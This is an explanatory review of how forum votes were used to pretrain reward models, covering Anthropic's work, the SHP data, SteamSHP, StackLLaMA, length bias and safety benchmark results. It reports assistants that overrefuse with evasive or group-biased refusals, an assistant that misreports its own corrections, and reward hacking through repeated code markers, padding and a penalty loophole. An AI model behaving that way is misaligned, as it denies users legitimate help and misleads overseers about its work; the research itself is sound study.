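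The models trained only on harmlessness comparisons after the votes scored far below chance on *helpfulness*. If vote pretraining had taught them to prefer useful answers, 42,000 comparisons were enough to reverse that, even though the 2021 collection was about 200 times as large and the team used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times higher for the votes than for the paid comparisons. A preference learned from votes evidently doesn't last long when later labels contradict it. This is reassuring for a developer who worries that votes will make a reward model permanently favour harmful answers, but any benefit from the votes may not last either.

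Larger reward models handled the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and only 1.5% in the largest. The researchers suggested that a reward model may first classify a request as ordinary or dangerous and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models classify requests more accurately. A large model could then keep what it learned from votes about ordinary questions and apply a different preference to dangerous ones. It would need other data to learn that second preference, because forum votes contain few examples of it.

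Recognising dangerous requests seems to take very little data. Bai and colleagues separately measured how far a language model's internal representation of a prompt lay from its representations of ordinary helpfulness prompts. Without using any red-teaming examples, they found that a random red-teaming prompt lay farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten examples, a detector built on the largest model got about 94% right. Some of this probably reflects differences in topic rather than danger, but it weakens the case for using votes to teach a model what harm looks like. The model mainly lacks the rule that such requests call for a different kind of reply.

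### What made the assistants refuse

The team trained some assistants with reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and others with reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Workers found the helpfulness-only assistants far easier to provoke. Both groups' reward models had the same vote pretraining, so the difference must come from the harmlessness comparisons. Votes could still have helped both groups slightly, but votes and helpfulness comparisons together were clearly not enough to make the assistants harmless.

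Harmlessness training also went too far. Many early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to the red-teaming data, which contained examples of what to avoid but few very good responses to harmful requests, so "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. They hoped for an assistant that would explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan, like a hostage negotiator. For the time being, they reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

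Forum votes also had a smaller, separate influence on these assistants. Reinforcement learning started from a context-distilled model, and the text used for distillation included Stack Exchange questions, each paired with a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply.

Later, the team tested the trained models on popular and unpopular answers from Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network. The models gave popular answers a larger probability advantage than a language model fine-tuned on code did. This fits the idea that votes and helpfulness comparisons reward similar things. It could also result from the votes themselves, since the reward models had trained on Stack Exchange pairs.

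### TruthfulQA and calibration

Reinforcement learning raised the large assistants' scores on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and the gain grew with model size. The researchers linked this to their instructions, which told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and warned them not to reward false statements. If that explanation is right, the gain came from the paid comparisons rather than the vote pretraining.

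The explanation is plausible, but other stages could have contributed. The reward models had also trained on votes and on reverted Wikipedia edits, some of which removed falsehoods. Context distillation may also have helped, because its prompt had slightly raised the largest models' TruthfulQA scores in 2021. Without examples in their prompts, the trained assistants improved on the test slightly less than half as much as a plain language model does when its prompt includes fifty examples.

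The calibration results are about the reward models, not the assistants' own statements of confidence. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted very accurately how often people would prefer one reply to another. Those trained on both kinds of comparison were slightly underconfident. The final stage of training probably explains most of this accuracy, since the test used held-out comparisons from the same collection as that stage. Calibration was worse at high scores, which reinforcement learning trains the assistant to reach. The last reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the first batch of data but only 67% of those from the final batch, in which the replies were better.

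One of the example conversations contains a failure of honesty that neither TruthfulQA nor the calibration test would detect. A user asked for corrections to a short text about a shopping trip. The assistant corrected it well but then gave a false account of its corrections, listing "shop/shoppe" among the mistakes although the user had spelled "shop" correctly.

Bai and colleagues did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest, because workers can't penalise errors they don't notice. The same argument applies to forum voters, although specialists should notice more errors.

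### Replacing the human harmlessness labels

Later in 2022, Anthropic tried replacing human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a conversation, two replies and one of sixteen written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful reply. They used the probabilities the model assigned to the two replies as the label. They then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these pairs and 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, and used it to train an assistant.

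Vote pretraining probably remained part of the process. The researchers write that they trained the reward model as in the earlier paper, and that everything after the labelling was "exactly the same as RLHF". Their description of the method doesn't mention preference-model pretraining by name. But they report smaller changes, such as improved base models and the removal of context distillation, so they would presumably have reported dropping a whole stage of reward-model training.

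If the votes did remain, the results are further evidence that harmlessness came from something other than the votes. The team trained a separate model to predict workers' 0-to-4 ratings of how harmful a conversation was, and used it to score replies to 64 red-teaming prompts. The helpfulness-only assistant became more harmful as reinforcement learning went on, while the assistants trained with human or AI harmlessness labels became less harmful. The researchers warned that the ratings behind this score may be inconsistent because workers grade differently, but the opposite trends are what one would expect if the harmlessness labels were what made the assistants less harmful.

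In the basic version of the method, an ordinary pretrained language model wrote the labels. It had a few worked examples in its prompt but no training on votes or human comparisons. On 438 test comparisons, larger language models were better at picking the better reply, and they improved further when they wrote out their reasoning first. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human labels. So these models had apparently learned from ordinary text much of what they needed to tell which of two replies was more harmful, and a written instruction was enough to make them use it. Vote pretraining would be worth doing for harmlessness only if it added something beyond that.

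The same paper shows that harmlessness ratings depend heavily on the instructions given to raters. This time the researchers told workers to prefer the reply that engaged with the question when two replies were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the assistant trained on the old human labels had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the helpfulness-only assistant. Bai and colleagues suspected that the old labels had rewarded evasion. For example, when asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the old assistant said only that it couldn't respond to this content, while the new one discussed racial bias in the justice system.

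### An audit of the harmlessness labels

Two years later, researchers at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal checked what the human labels had actually rewarded. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 replies that the workers' choices had marked as the more harmless of a pair, a tenth of the main red-teaming batch. They sorted the replies into three groups:

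| Type of preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses for safety reasons or explains what is wrong with the request | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model failed, for example by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question | 44.5% |
| Harmful: preferred only because the other reply was worse | 43.7% |

The auditors sorted the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the acceptable group is so small that a moderate number of errors wouldn't change the overall finding. Some of the prompts weren't dangerous. One worker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

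These labels are therefore a poor test of vote-trained reward models in particular. Forum votes should train a model to score nonsense below a clear answer, but in the unhelpful group the nonsense is often the "correct" choice. If a reward model always ranked the failed reply lower, and the other reply in those pairs were always coherent, it would score only 55.5% even if it ranked every remaining pair correctly. A score near or below 50% on this data could mean that a reward model ranks harmful replies higher, or only that it ranks broken ones lower. A high score could come partly from ranking failed replies above coherent ones.

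Models trained on the labels nevertheless learn to refuse. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small open language models on the pairs without a separate reward model, using either the helpfulness portion or the full dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of dangerous requests and pseudo-harmful ones (innocent requests that sound dangerous).

| Language model | Refused dangerous requests: helpfulness data / full data | Refused pseudo-harmful requests: helpfulness data / full data |
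|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 61.2% | 0.1% / 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% / 44.2% | 0.1% / 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% / 62.5% | 0.1% / 26.0% |

None of these models had vote pretraining, so models can learn to refuse without it. But the auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and many of the replies they found only apologised for not understanding the question. Such replies would be expected from training on labels that so often reward failure.

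The models also learned to associate certain groups of people with danger. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming prompts than in the helpfulness ones, while the reverse is true of "old" and "young". When asked innocent questions about different groups, GPT-2 Large trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. After the auditors removed all training examples whose prompts named such groups, refusals fell for almost all the groups.

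Chehbouni and colleagues argue that failures like these have led researchers to overestimate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. About half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed mentioned the trade-off, and generally treated it as a consequence of making models safe rather than of crude objectives or poor data. But refusing an innocent question because it names an ethnic group doesn't make anyone safer. Bai and colleagues had also partly blamed their own data collection, but they expected some real tension to remain. Below-chance scores on these labels probably reflect both that real conflict and the labels' bias toward evasive and broken replies, and the audit doesn't show how much each contributes.

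## 2022 and 2023: the Stanford Human Preferences data and StackLLaMA

Anthropic published its paid comparisons but not its forum pairs, so outside researchers who wanted to train on votes had to collect their own. A team at Stanford University built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from Reddit votes and trained reward models on it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, trained an assistant called StackLLaMA against a reward model trained only on Stack Exchange votes. Neither group reported any test of harmlessness or honesty. Another team then followed Hugging Face's recipe and found that a large part of what such a reward model rewards is length.

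Open human preference data has stayed scarce, which helps explain why forum votes continued to appeal to researchers without a budget for annotators. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released fully open human preference data along with its methods for collecting it.

### Which comment came first

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky at Stanford began with a problem with Reddit's scores. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a higher score may mean a comment is better or only that it is older. Askell and colleagues had counted the Reddit comment with more upvotes as the better one.

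The Stanford team kept a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later. An earlier comment might have scored higher only because more people saw it, but a later one had less time to collect votes, so a head start can't explain its lead.

One example in the Stanford Human Preferences data comes from r/AskCulinary. A user asks how to take apart about ten pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds. One comment, with a score of 340, suggests soaking the fruit in an enzyme called Pectinex. Another, with a score of 166, explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks. The pair qualifies because the Pectinex comment appeared two seconds after the other. The dataset stores their *score ratio*, 340 divided by 166, or 2.05, as a measure of how strongly readers preferred the winner. If the comments had appeared in the opposite order, the pair would not have qualified,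 although a two-second difference can hardly have affected the votes.

(One line in the team's list of selection rules has the order backwards, with the winner written no later than the loser. The introduction, the definition of the time field and the raspberry example all agree that the winner comes later, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

The losing comment doesn't answer the question, but it still has 166 points, presumably because readers found it interesting. A reward model trained on vote pairs learns which comment people liked more. In this pair the more useful comment won, but many people upvoted the other for reasons unrelated to seeds.

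The timing rule leaves another bias in place. Reddit displays scores publicly, and the Stanford team cites 2013 research showing that a high score attracts more upvotes. Readers who voted without seeing the score might have ranked the comments differently. Later commenters can also read earlier replies and improve on them, so the winners in SHP may be better partly for that reason.

### What the filters removed

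The team chose 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers, where posts ask for something and readers value replies for being helpful. The replies also had to have some objective basis, so r/AskScience qualified and r/AskAmericans didn't. Reddit makes it hard to list more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the researchers searched for 25 posts similar to each of those and collected up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They took at most 50 comments from each post, enough to form 1,225 pairs, but few posts yielded close to that many.

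They then kept only unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10 and no adult content. They excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who had asked. Both comments in a pair needed a score of at least 2. These filters left 385,563 pairs.

The minimum score matters a great deal for harmlessness. A comment with a score of 2 has one more upvote than downvotes, so a comment that readers voted down can't appear in SHP, even as the worse half of a pair. Training on SHP therefore gives a reward model almost no training in scoring an answer low because people found it cruel or dangerous. In 2021 Askell and colleagues had given unpopular Stack Exchange answers a score of −1, which allowed them to appear as the worse answer in a pair.

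The researchers say SHP is not intended for reducing harm, because they didn't design it to include the toxic content needed to train a good toxicity detector. They recommend Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons instead. They chose well-moderated subreddits with policies against harassment and bigotry, but warn that some discriminatory or harmful language may remain. Users of these forums also don't represent the wider population, since Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

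SHP's creators also warn that the preferred comment in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no evidence. They name r/AskHistorians as an exception, since its moderators expect citations, but it supplies only 3,541 pairs, less than 1% of the total. Cooking and baking subreddits supply about a quarter. In r/AskScienceFiction, people answer questions about fictional worlds as if those worlds were real, and a reward model trained on SHP is trained on 32,945 pairs from there, about nine times as many as from r/AskHistorians.

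In July 2023, Stanford's language-processing group, Stanford NLP, uploaded *SHP-2*, which applies the same method to 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas, 70 of them subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. It is more than twelve times as large as the first version but smaller than Anthropic's private Stack Exchange collection of 2021. The labels are again meant to show which reply is more helpful, rather than which is less harmful.

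One of the sample pairs in SHP-2 is about honesty. On the Stack Exchange site for academics, an anonymous peer reviewer asks what to say if an author asks, "did you review my paper?" The reviewer would sometimes rather not reveal it but doesn't want to lie. One answer, with a score of 2, says it's fine to admit it if you wish. More than six hours later, another user told the story of Howard Percy Robertson, who refereed a paper by Einstein and Rosen and apparently never told Einstein. That answer has a score of 5, so the label marks it as the better one on a difference of three points. The voters may have agreed with Robertson's silence, or they may have enjoyed an anecdote about Einstein, but the reward model gets the same label either way.

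### SteamSHP

In February 2023 Stanford NLP also published reward models called SteamSHP. One of them, *SteamSHP-Large*, is a fine-tuned version of FLAN-T5-large, an open Google model with 780 million parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. SteamSHP reads the post, two responses, and then the question of which response is better, and outputs the letter A or B. The reward models described so far instead read one response and output a number.

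The model's developers give the example of someone who received 50 pounds of limes instead of 5. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other is "Lime marmalade lol". The model picks the second reply, which may be a good guess at what Reddit would upvote.

To score a single reply, the user puts it in the first position and a full stop in the second, then takes the probability that the model outputs A. The frozen lime juice reply scores 0.86. Nearly any reply beats a full stop, so most scores lie between 0.8 and 1.0, but ranking replies by these scores is only half a percentage point less accurate than showing the model both replies at once. A developer could therefore use SteamSHP for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning.

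On held-out pairs, SteamSHP-Large predicted the preferred reply 72.0% of the time. Its accuracy varied considerably by subject:

| Source of the test pairs | Pairs in SHP | SteamSHP-Large accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskSocialScience | 3,041 | 82.3% |
| r/LegalAdvice | 23,287 | 79.6% |
| r/AskPhysics | 8,360 | 78.9% |
| r/AskHistorians | 3,541 | 74.8% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons | not part of SHP | 73.1% |
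| r/AskEngineers | 62,888 | 71.5% |
| r/ChangeMyView | 41,646 | 69.8% |
| r/AskScience | 15,192 | 69.3% |
| r/AskDocs (medical questions) | 7,219 | 69.2% |
| r/AskPhilosophy | 11,592 | 68.4% |
| r/AskBaking | 47,647 | 66.6% |

The highest figure comes from fewer than 200 test pairs, so it could easily be off by five points. Baking has the lowest accuracy despite having one of the largest shares of the data, which suggests that votes on baking advice are harder to predict. Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl* has about four times as many parameters but did little better, reaching 72.8%.

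These figures measure how well the model predicts popularity. An accuracy of 69% on medical questions means SteamSHP usually picks the comment that r/AskDocs readers upvoted more, which might not be the one a doctor would pick.

The Stanford team also found that accuracy is poor when a model is trained on one subreddit and tested on an unrelated one, such as r/AskCulinary and r/AskCarGuys. This is a bad sign for direct transfer. If a model trained on votes about cooking advice predicts votes about car repairs poorly, it is unlikely to prefer a refusal over instructions for making a weapon. The finding is weaker evidence against transfer through fine-tuning, since Stack Exchange pretraining had helped reward models learn to judge summaries in 2021.

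### Why SteamSHP isn't a pure test of votes

SteamSHP was trained on Anthropic's paid helpfulness comparisons as well as Reddit data. Of the 392,000 training examples available to its developers, about 349,000 came from SHP's training portion, which leaves about 43,000 from Anthropic.

Anthropic's paid comparisons made up a bigger share of the final training set than those numbers suggest, possibly as much as a third, because the team used only 125,000 examples and didn't thin out these comparisons the way it did SHP. From SHP, the team took only pairs in which the winner's score was at least twice the loser's, and at most five pairs per post. They found that using fewer pairs with a stronger signal worked better than using all of them. They also dropped examples longer than the model's limit of 512 tokens.

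Because SteamSHP was trained on both Reddit votes and paid helpfulness comparisons, it is hard to draw conclusions from it about how votes affect harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had found that reward models trained mainly on this kind of paid comparison scored far below chance on harmlessness. If SteamSHP prefers harmful replies, the paid comparisons may be the main cause, with little effect from the votes. Researchers would have to compare SteamSHP with a model trained only on the Reddit pairs before attributing that preference to the votes.

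SteamSHP's developers say that nobody should use it "to detect toxicity, make ethical judgments, or for a similar purpose". They add that the replies people find more helpful aren't guaranteed to be more factual, and that Anthropic had found that models optimised for human preference can become obsequious at the expense of the truth. These warnings follow from how the developers built the data. They published no safety results with them, but Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues later tested SteamSHP on RewardBench's safety pairs.

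### StackLLaMA, step by step

StackLLaMA comes closer to a pure test of forum votes, since its reward model was trained without paid comparisons. Hugging Face published it in April 2023 with a guide that shows each stage of RLHF on public data. The team started with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had recently released. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

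The first stage was *supervised fine-tuning*. The team continued ordinary language-model training for a few thousand steps on Stack Exchange text, so that the model would already write in the site's style when the later stages began.

The StackLLaMA team scored answers for the reward model with the 2021 formula from Askell and colleagues, and drew at most ten pairs of answers from any one question. They trained on 100,000 pairs and tested on another 50,000. Unlike Askell and colleagues, they used the ordinary ranking loss instead of GOOD and BAD labels, and they didn't fine-tune on human comparisons afterwards. The reward model picked the more popular answer 67% of the time, on a task the team called very hard even for human annotators.

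The last stage was reinforcement learning on Stack Exchange questions, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward included a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model that the team had started with:

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, and p_start is the probability that the starting model assigns to the same answer. If training has made an answer twice as likely, the logarithm is 0.69, and β sets the size of the resulting penalty. The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The KL penalty is needed because a reward model is only reliable for text that resembles its training data. Without the penalty, the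 assistant could start producing gibberish that scores well.

Hugging Face saw something similar in some runs. The reward suddenly shot up, and the team found that the answers were mostly the three backticks that start a block of code, repeated many times. Stack Exchange answers with code blocks usually get more votes than those without, so the reward model had learned to score the marker highly whether or not any code followed. The team saw this fairly rarely and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in general.

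The penalty can't be negative on average when the model freely chooses every token, but it can be when software forces or forbids tokens, as it sometimes does to pad short answers or to stop an answer from ending too early. Suppose the starting model gives a forced token a probability of 0.1 and training lowers that to 0.001. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is −4.6, and subtracting a negative number raises the reward. The model can then earn reward by making forced tokens less likely, regardless of the quality of its answers. Hugging Face advised developers to use simple sampling at first. It also reported occasional spikes in the loss that it hadn't yet explained.

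The average reward rose and levelled off after about 1,000 steps. The team presented a sample answer and an online demo as evidence of what the finished assistant could do. They described the sample as coherent but said not to trust its advice yet. They didn't compare the assistant with the version from before reinforcement learning, and said that anyone building a real product would have to evaluate it and compare it with other models.

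So the first public assistant of this kind was released without any measurement of its helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. It would have been a good model to test, since neither its reward model nor its fine-tuning used any safety data. In the model card, *Llama-se-rl-peft*, Beeching, Belkada and colleagues (2023) recommend it for questions on subjects that Stack Exchange covers, such as programming and physics, and warn that its answers may be incorrect or misleading, but they don't mention dangerous requests.

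Hugging Face included the recipe in the documentation of its training library, TRL, as the example *Using LLaMA models with TRL*. This gave other researchers a ready-made way to study reward models trained on votes.

### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used that recipe to investigate a known side effect of RLHF, longer answers. Earlier researchers had noticed this and mostly dismissed it as an artefact of PPO. Singhal's team asked how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone.

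Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three kinds of preference data. The first was 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs, prepared using Hugging Face's method. The second was WebGPT, in which human annotators compared long answers to questions. The third was RLCD, in which a language model was instructed to write one better and one worse reply to each prompt.

They separated the effect of length from everything else by grouping answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing rewards before and after training within each range. Suppose short answers average a reward of 0 before training and 0.2 afterwards, while long ones go from 1 to 1.2. If the share of long answers also rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 0.2 to 1.0. The total gain is 0.8, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.2, so three quarters of the gain came from writing more long answers.

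In the actual experiment, the results were:

| Training data | Source of the labels | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Votes | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | Language model | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |
| WebGPT | Hired annotators | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |

Longer answers accounted for nearly half the gain on Stack Exchange, the smallest share among the three datasets. The reward model trained on votes on technical questions apparently learned more than length, while the one trained on the paid WebGPT comparisons learned almost nothing else that PPO could use.

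The comparison makes the votes look better than they should, though. Singhal and colleagues note that the Stack Exchange model already wrote answers close to the length limit, so it could gain little by writing more. They also found that after PPO it tended to write without stopping, even when they raised the limit. With more room, length might well have accounted for a larger share.

Next, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was 250 tokens for Stack Exchange. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared answers to 500 questions with those given before reinforcement learning. The panel preferred the assistant trained on votes 58% of the time and the one trained on length 59% of the time. When the method was just to write eight answers and keep the longest, the panel preferred the result 57% of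 the time.

The differences between those three figures are well within the margin of error, so a reward that used no votes did as well as a reward model trained on 100,000 vote pairs. One explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the simulated annotators also favor long answers. But on the other two datasets, RLCD and WebGPT, keeping the longest of eight answers won only about half the time. The length-trained assistants did better there with shorter answers, so training for length evidently changed the answers in other ways too.

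Singhal and colleagues' sample answers suggest what the extra words can look like. One user wanted to detect when somebody unplugs the power cord from a phone running Symbian, an old operating system. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave little more than a list of links. Afterwards, it gave detailed instructions for Android. Another user asked how men's and women's speech differs in Korean. The trained model said that the word for "bread" changes its meaning depending on the tone, but standard Korean doesn't distinguish words by tone. Training made the model's mistakes longer and more authoritative in tone, though it didn't clearly make the model less truthful, because its earlier answers to these questions were also poor.

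### Where the preference for length came from

Some of the bias toward longer answers was in the votes. In the Stack Exchange data, always choosing the longer answer gives the right label 59.6% of the time. The team's own reward model reached 70% and Hugging Face's reached 67%, on different test pairs, so comparing lengths alone can achieve a good part of what looks like skill at judging answers.

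The reward model exaggerated this tendency. Across eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with length. The researchers tracked its score for each training pair over several rounds of training, and it never became confident about most pairs. Where it did, it generally favoured the longer answer, including in most cases where it was confidently wrong. They concluded that reward models have difficulty learning subtler qualities from preference data and rely on length, which is easier to learn.

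Changing the reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem. Tripling the KL penalty shortened the Stack Exchange answers only from 257 tokens to 250, and the simulated annotators liked them less. Hugging Face had hoped that this penalty would stop a model from exploiting flaws in the reward. It may stop endless backticks, but it does little to prevent padding, because a padded answer still resembles ordinary text. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened Stack Exchange answers, from 203 tokens to 248.

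Changing the data worked better. The team removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The new reward model predicted votes less accurately, at 61.9%, but its scores no longer rose with length (the correlation was −0.09). The assistant trained against it gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard assistant's 57% of the time. This is the paper's best evidence that votes contain useful information besides length. The same fix failed on RLCD, where scores still correlated strongly with length.

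A second fix left the lengths unchanged and added examples that paired an unpopular answer with a popular answer to a different question. The unpopular answer was labelled as better because it was on topic. The fix raised accuracy on Stack Exchange to 72.6% and lowered the correlation with length to 0.37. The resulting assistant still wrote long answers, but they beat the standard assistant's 58% of the time.

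These findings all concern small models from 2023. When Singhal and colleagues trained reward models with 13 billion parameters, accuracy rose only slightly, but they used far fewer than the 15 million pairs that Wang and colleagues collected two years later. Later reward models still had the same weakness, as RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example showed in 2024.

Length also matters for harmlessness, because refusals tend to be short. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Reinforcement learning against it didn't make answers longer, although they eventually became strange in other ways. A reward model trained on votes, by contrast, tends to give longer answers higher scores. If somebody asks how to make a bomb, that tendency puts a two-line refusal at a disadvantage against a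 page of instructions. Balancing the vote pairs by length could remove the disadvantage, but Singhal and colleagues didn't test their balanced reward model on dangerous requests.

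## 2023 and 2024: vote-trained reward models tested on safety pairs

Two teams outside Stanford tested SteamSHP on safety pairs. Meta used the larger version, SteamSHP-XL, as a baseline for its own reward models in 2023, and Lambert and colleagues ran both sizes on RewardBench in 2024. When a dangerous request came with one refusal and one harmful reply, SteamSHP-XL scored the refusal higher only about one time in eight, far below the one in two expected from guessing. This result doesn't isolate the effect of votes, because the model also learned from Anthropic's paid helpfulness comparisons, according to Stanford NLP.

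### Meta's comparison

Llama 2 is a family of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta trained two reward models for its chat version, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) compares the accuracy of these two models with that of SteamSHP-XL and a reward model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, on six sets of test pairs.

| Test pairs | SteamSHP-XL | Open Assistant | Meta's helpfulness model | Meta's safety model |
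|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 75.7% | 55.0% | 80.0% | 65.2% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 66.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI summaries | 54.7% | 71.7% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| Meta helpfulness | 52.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta safety | 43.8% | 53.4% | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 34.2% | 68.4% | 71.0% | 74.7% |

SteamSHP-XL did best on the two kinds of comparison it had trained on. It transferred poorly even to other helpfulness comparisons, doing barely better than guessing on Meta's helpfulness pairs. But Meta's pairs are hard. When asked simply to choose the better answer, GPT-4 agreed with the labels on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs.

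Both of SteamSHP-XL's safety scores, 43.8% and 34.2%, are below 50%, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch of annotations, and a model that guessed on 1,000 pairs would score between about 47% and 53% in 19 out of 20 tests.

### What a score below 50% means

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house without leaving traces. One reply lists tools, the best time of day and ways to avoid the cameras, and the other refuses to help with a break-in. The label marks the refusal as better, so a reward model that gives the instructions 0.96 and the refusal 0.88 gets the pair wrong.

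A model that had learned nothing relevant would get about half of such pairs right, and the chance of it getting no more than one right out of ten is about 1%. So a model that consistently gets only one in ten right has learned to prefer something that the wrong reply usually has and the right one usually lacks.

SteamSHP-XL agrees with the labels on 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Reversing all its choices would raise that to 65.8%, close to the Open Assistant model's 68.4%. Its scores therefore contain nearly as much information about those labels as the Open Assistant model's do, but it usually gives the higher score to the response the labels reject.

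For a developer who uses the reward model as it is, this is worse than having no reward model. Suppose an assistant refuses a dangerous request half the time, at random. If it writes two replies and a reward model with no preference picks one, the user still gets a refusal half the time. If the reward model instead picks the refusal in only one of every ten mixed pairs (one refusal and one compliant reply), the user gets a refusal 30% of the time. Both replies are refusals 25% of the time, and mixed pairs, which occur 50% of the time, add another 5%. With sixteen replies to choose from, at least one would almost always be compliant, so refusals would be even rarer.

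Further training on human comparisons could reverse the preference, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which feature of the replies affects the model's scores. If SteamSHP scores short replies low, reversing that would make it favour all short replies, including unhelpful answers to innocent questions.

### Separating dangerous requests from innocent ones

Neither of Meta's two safety tests isolates the choice between answering and refusing. In Meta's safety data, only 18% of pairs set a safe reply against an unsafe one. Both replies were safe in 47% of pairs and unsafe in 35%. The breakdown of the test pairs is a guess, but if they had the same proportions and SteamSHP-XL got half of the other pairs right, its overall score of 43.8% would mean it got only about 16% of the safe-against-unsafe pairs right. A score near 50% could therefore hide a strong preference for unsafe replies over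 safe ones.

Anthropic's labels often favour broken replies, as Chehbouni and colleagues' audit showed, so SteamSHP-XL may have lost some points there for sensible choices.

RewardBench is cleaner, because its safety pairs set a refusal directly against an answer. Lambert and colleagues assembled the pairs partly by automatic methods and then checked them by hand. SteamSHP's results were:

| Type of request | Pairs | Better reply | SteamSHP-Large | SteamSHP-XL |
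|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | Refusal | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Offensive | 100 | Refusal | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Unsafe requests from XSTest | 154 | Refusal | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| Questions from Do-Not-Answer, a set that assistants should refuse | 136 | Refusal | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Pseudo-harmful requests from XSTest | 250 | Answer | 89.2% | 88.0% |

When the assistant should refuse, SteamSHP-XL's average accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs, was 12.2%, and SteamSHP-Large's was 11.0%. Noisy labels can't explain accuracy this low. On the 100 dangerous requests, SteamSHP-XL preferred the refusal three times.

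The apparent success in the last row comes from the same preference. SteamSHP-XL chose an answer over a refusal for 88.0% of the innocent requests and 87.8% of those that called for refusal. For SteamSHP-Large, the figures are 89.2% and 89.0%. Whether the request was dangerous made almost no difference to these rates. The models seem to have learned to prefer answers in general, rather than to prefer harm.

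The XSTest rows allow a fairer comparison because their safe and unsafe requests come from one collection. SteamSHP-XL chose the answer rather than the refusal for 79.9% of the unsafe requests and 88.0% of the safe ones. The eight-point difference is in the right direction and about twice its standard error, so the model may be slightly sensitive to danger, but far too little to be useful for safety.

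(Lambert and colleagues print overall safety scores of 28.1% and 29.0% for the two models. Weighting the subsets by their size, which is the rule the researchers describe, gives 37.4% and 37.8% instead. Both versions are close to the 34% that a model would get by always favouring the answer.)

SteamSHP also scored below 50% on tests that have nothing to do with safety. The larger model's results for RewardBench's other categories were:

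- 85.5% on ordinary chat, where the better reply is usually much better
- 36.8% on hard chat, which includes polished replies that answer a slightly different question from the one asked
- 38.4% on reasoning

In the reasoning category, SteamSHP-XL chose correct code over buggy code between 50% and 57% of the time, depending on the programming language, which suggests that it had learned little or nothing about bugs. On mathematics it got 23.3% right, so it usually scored a flawed machine-written solution above a correct reference answer. Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the better reply is generally no longer than the worse one, which puts any model that favors long replies at a disadvantage. That disadvantage may also explain some of the low safety scores.

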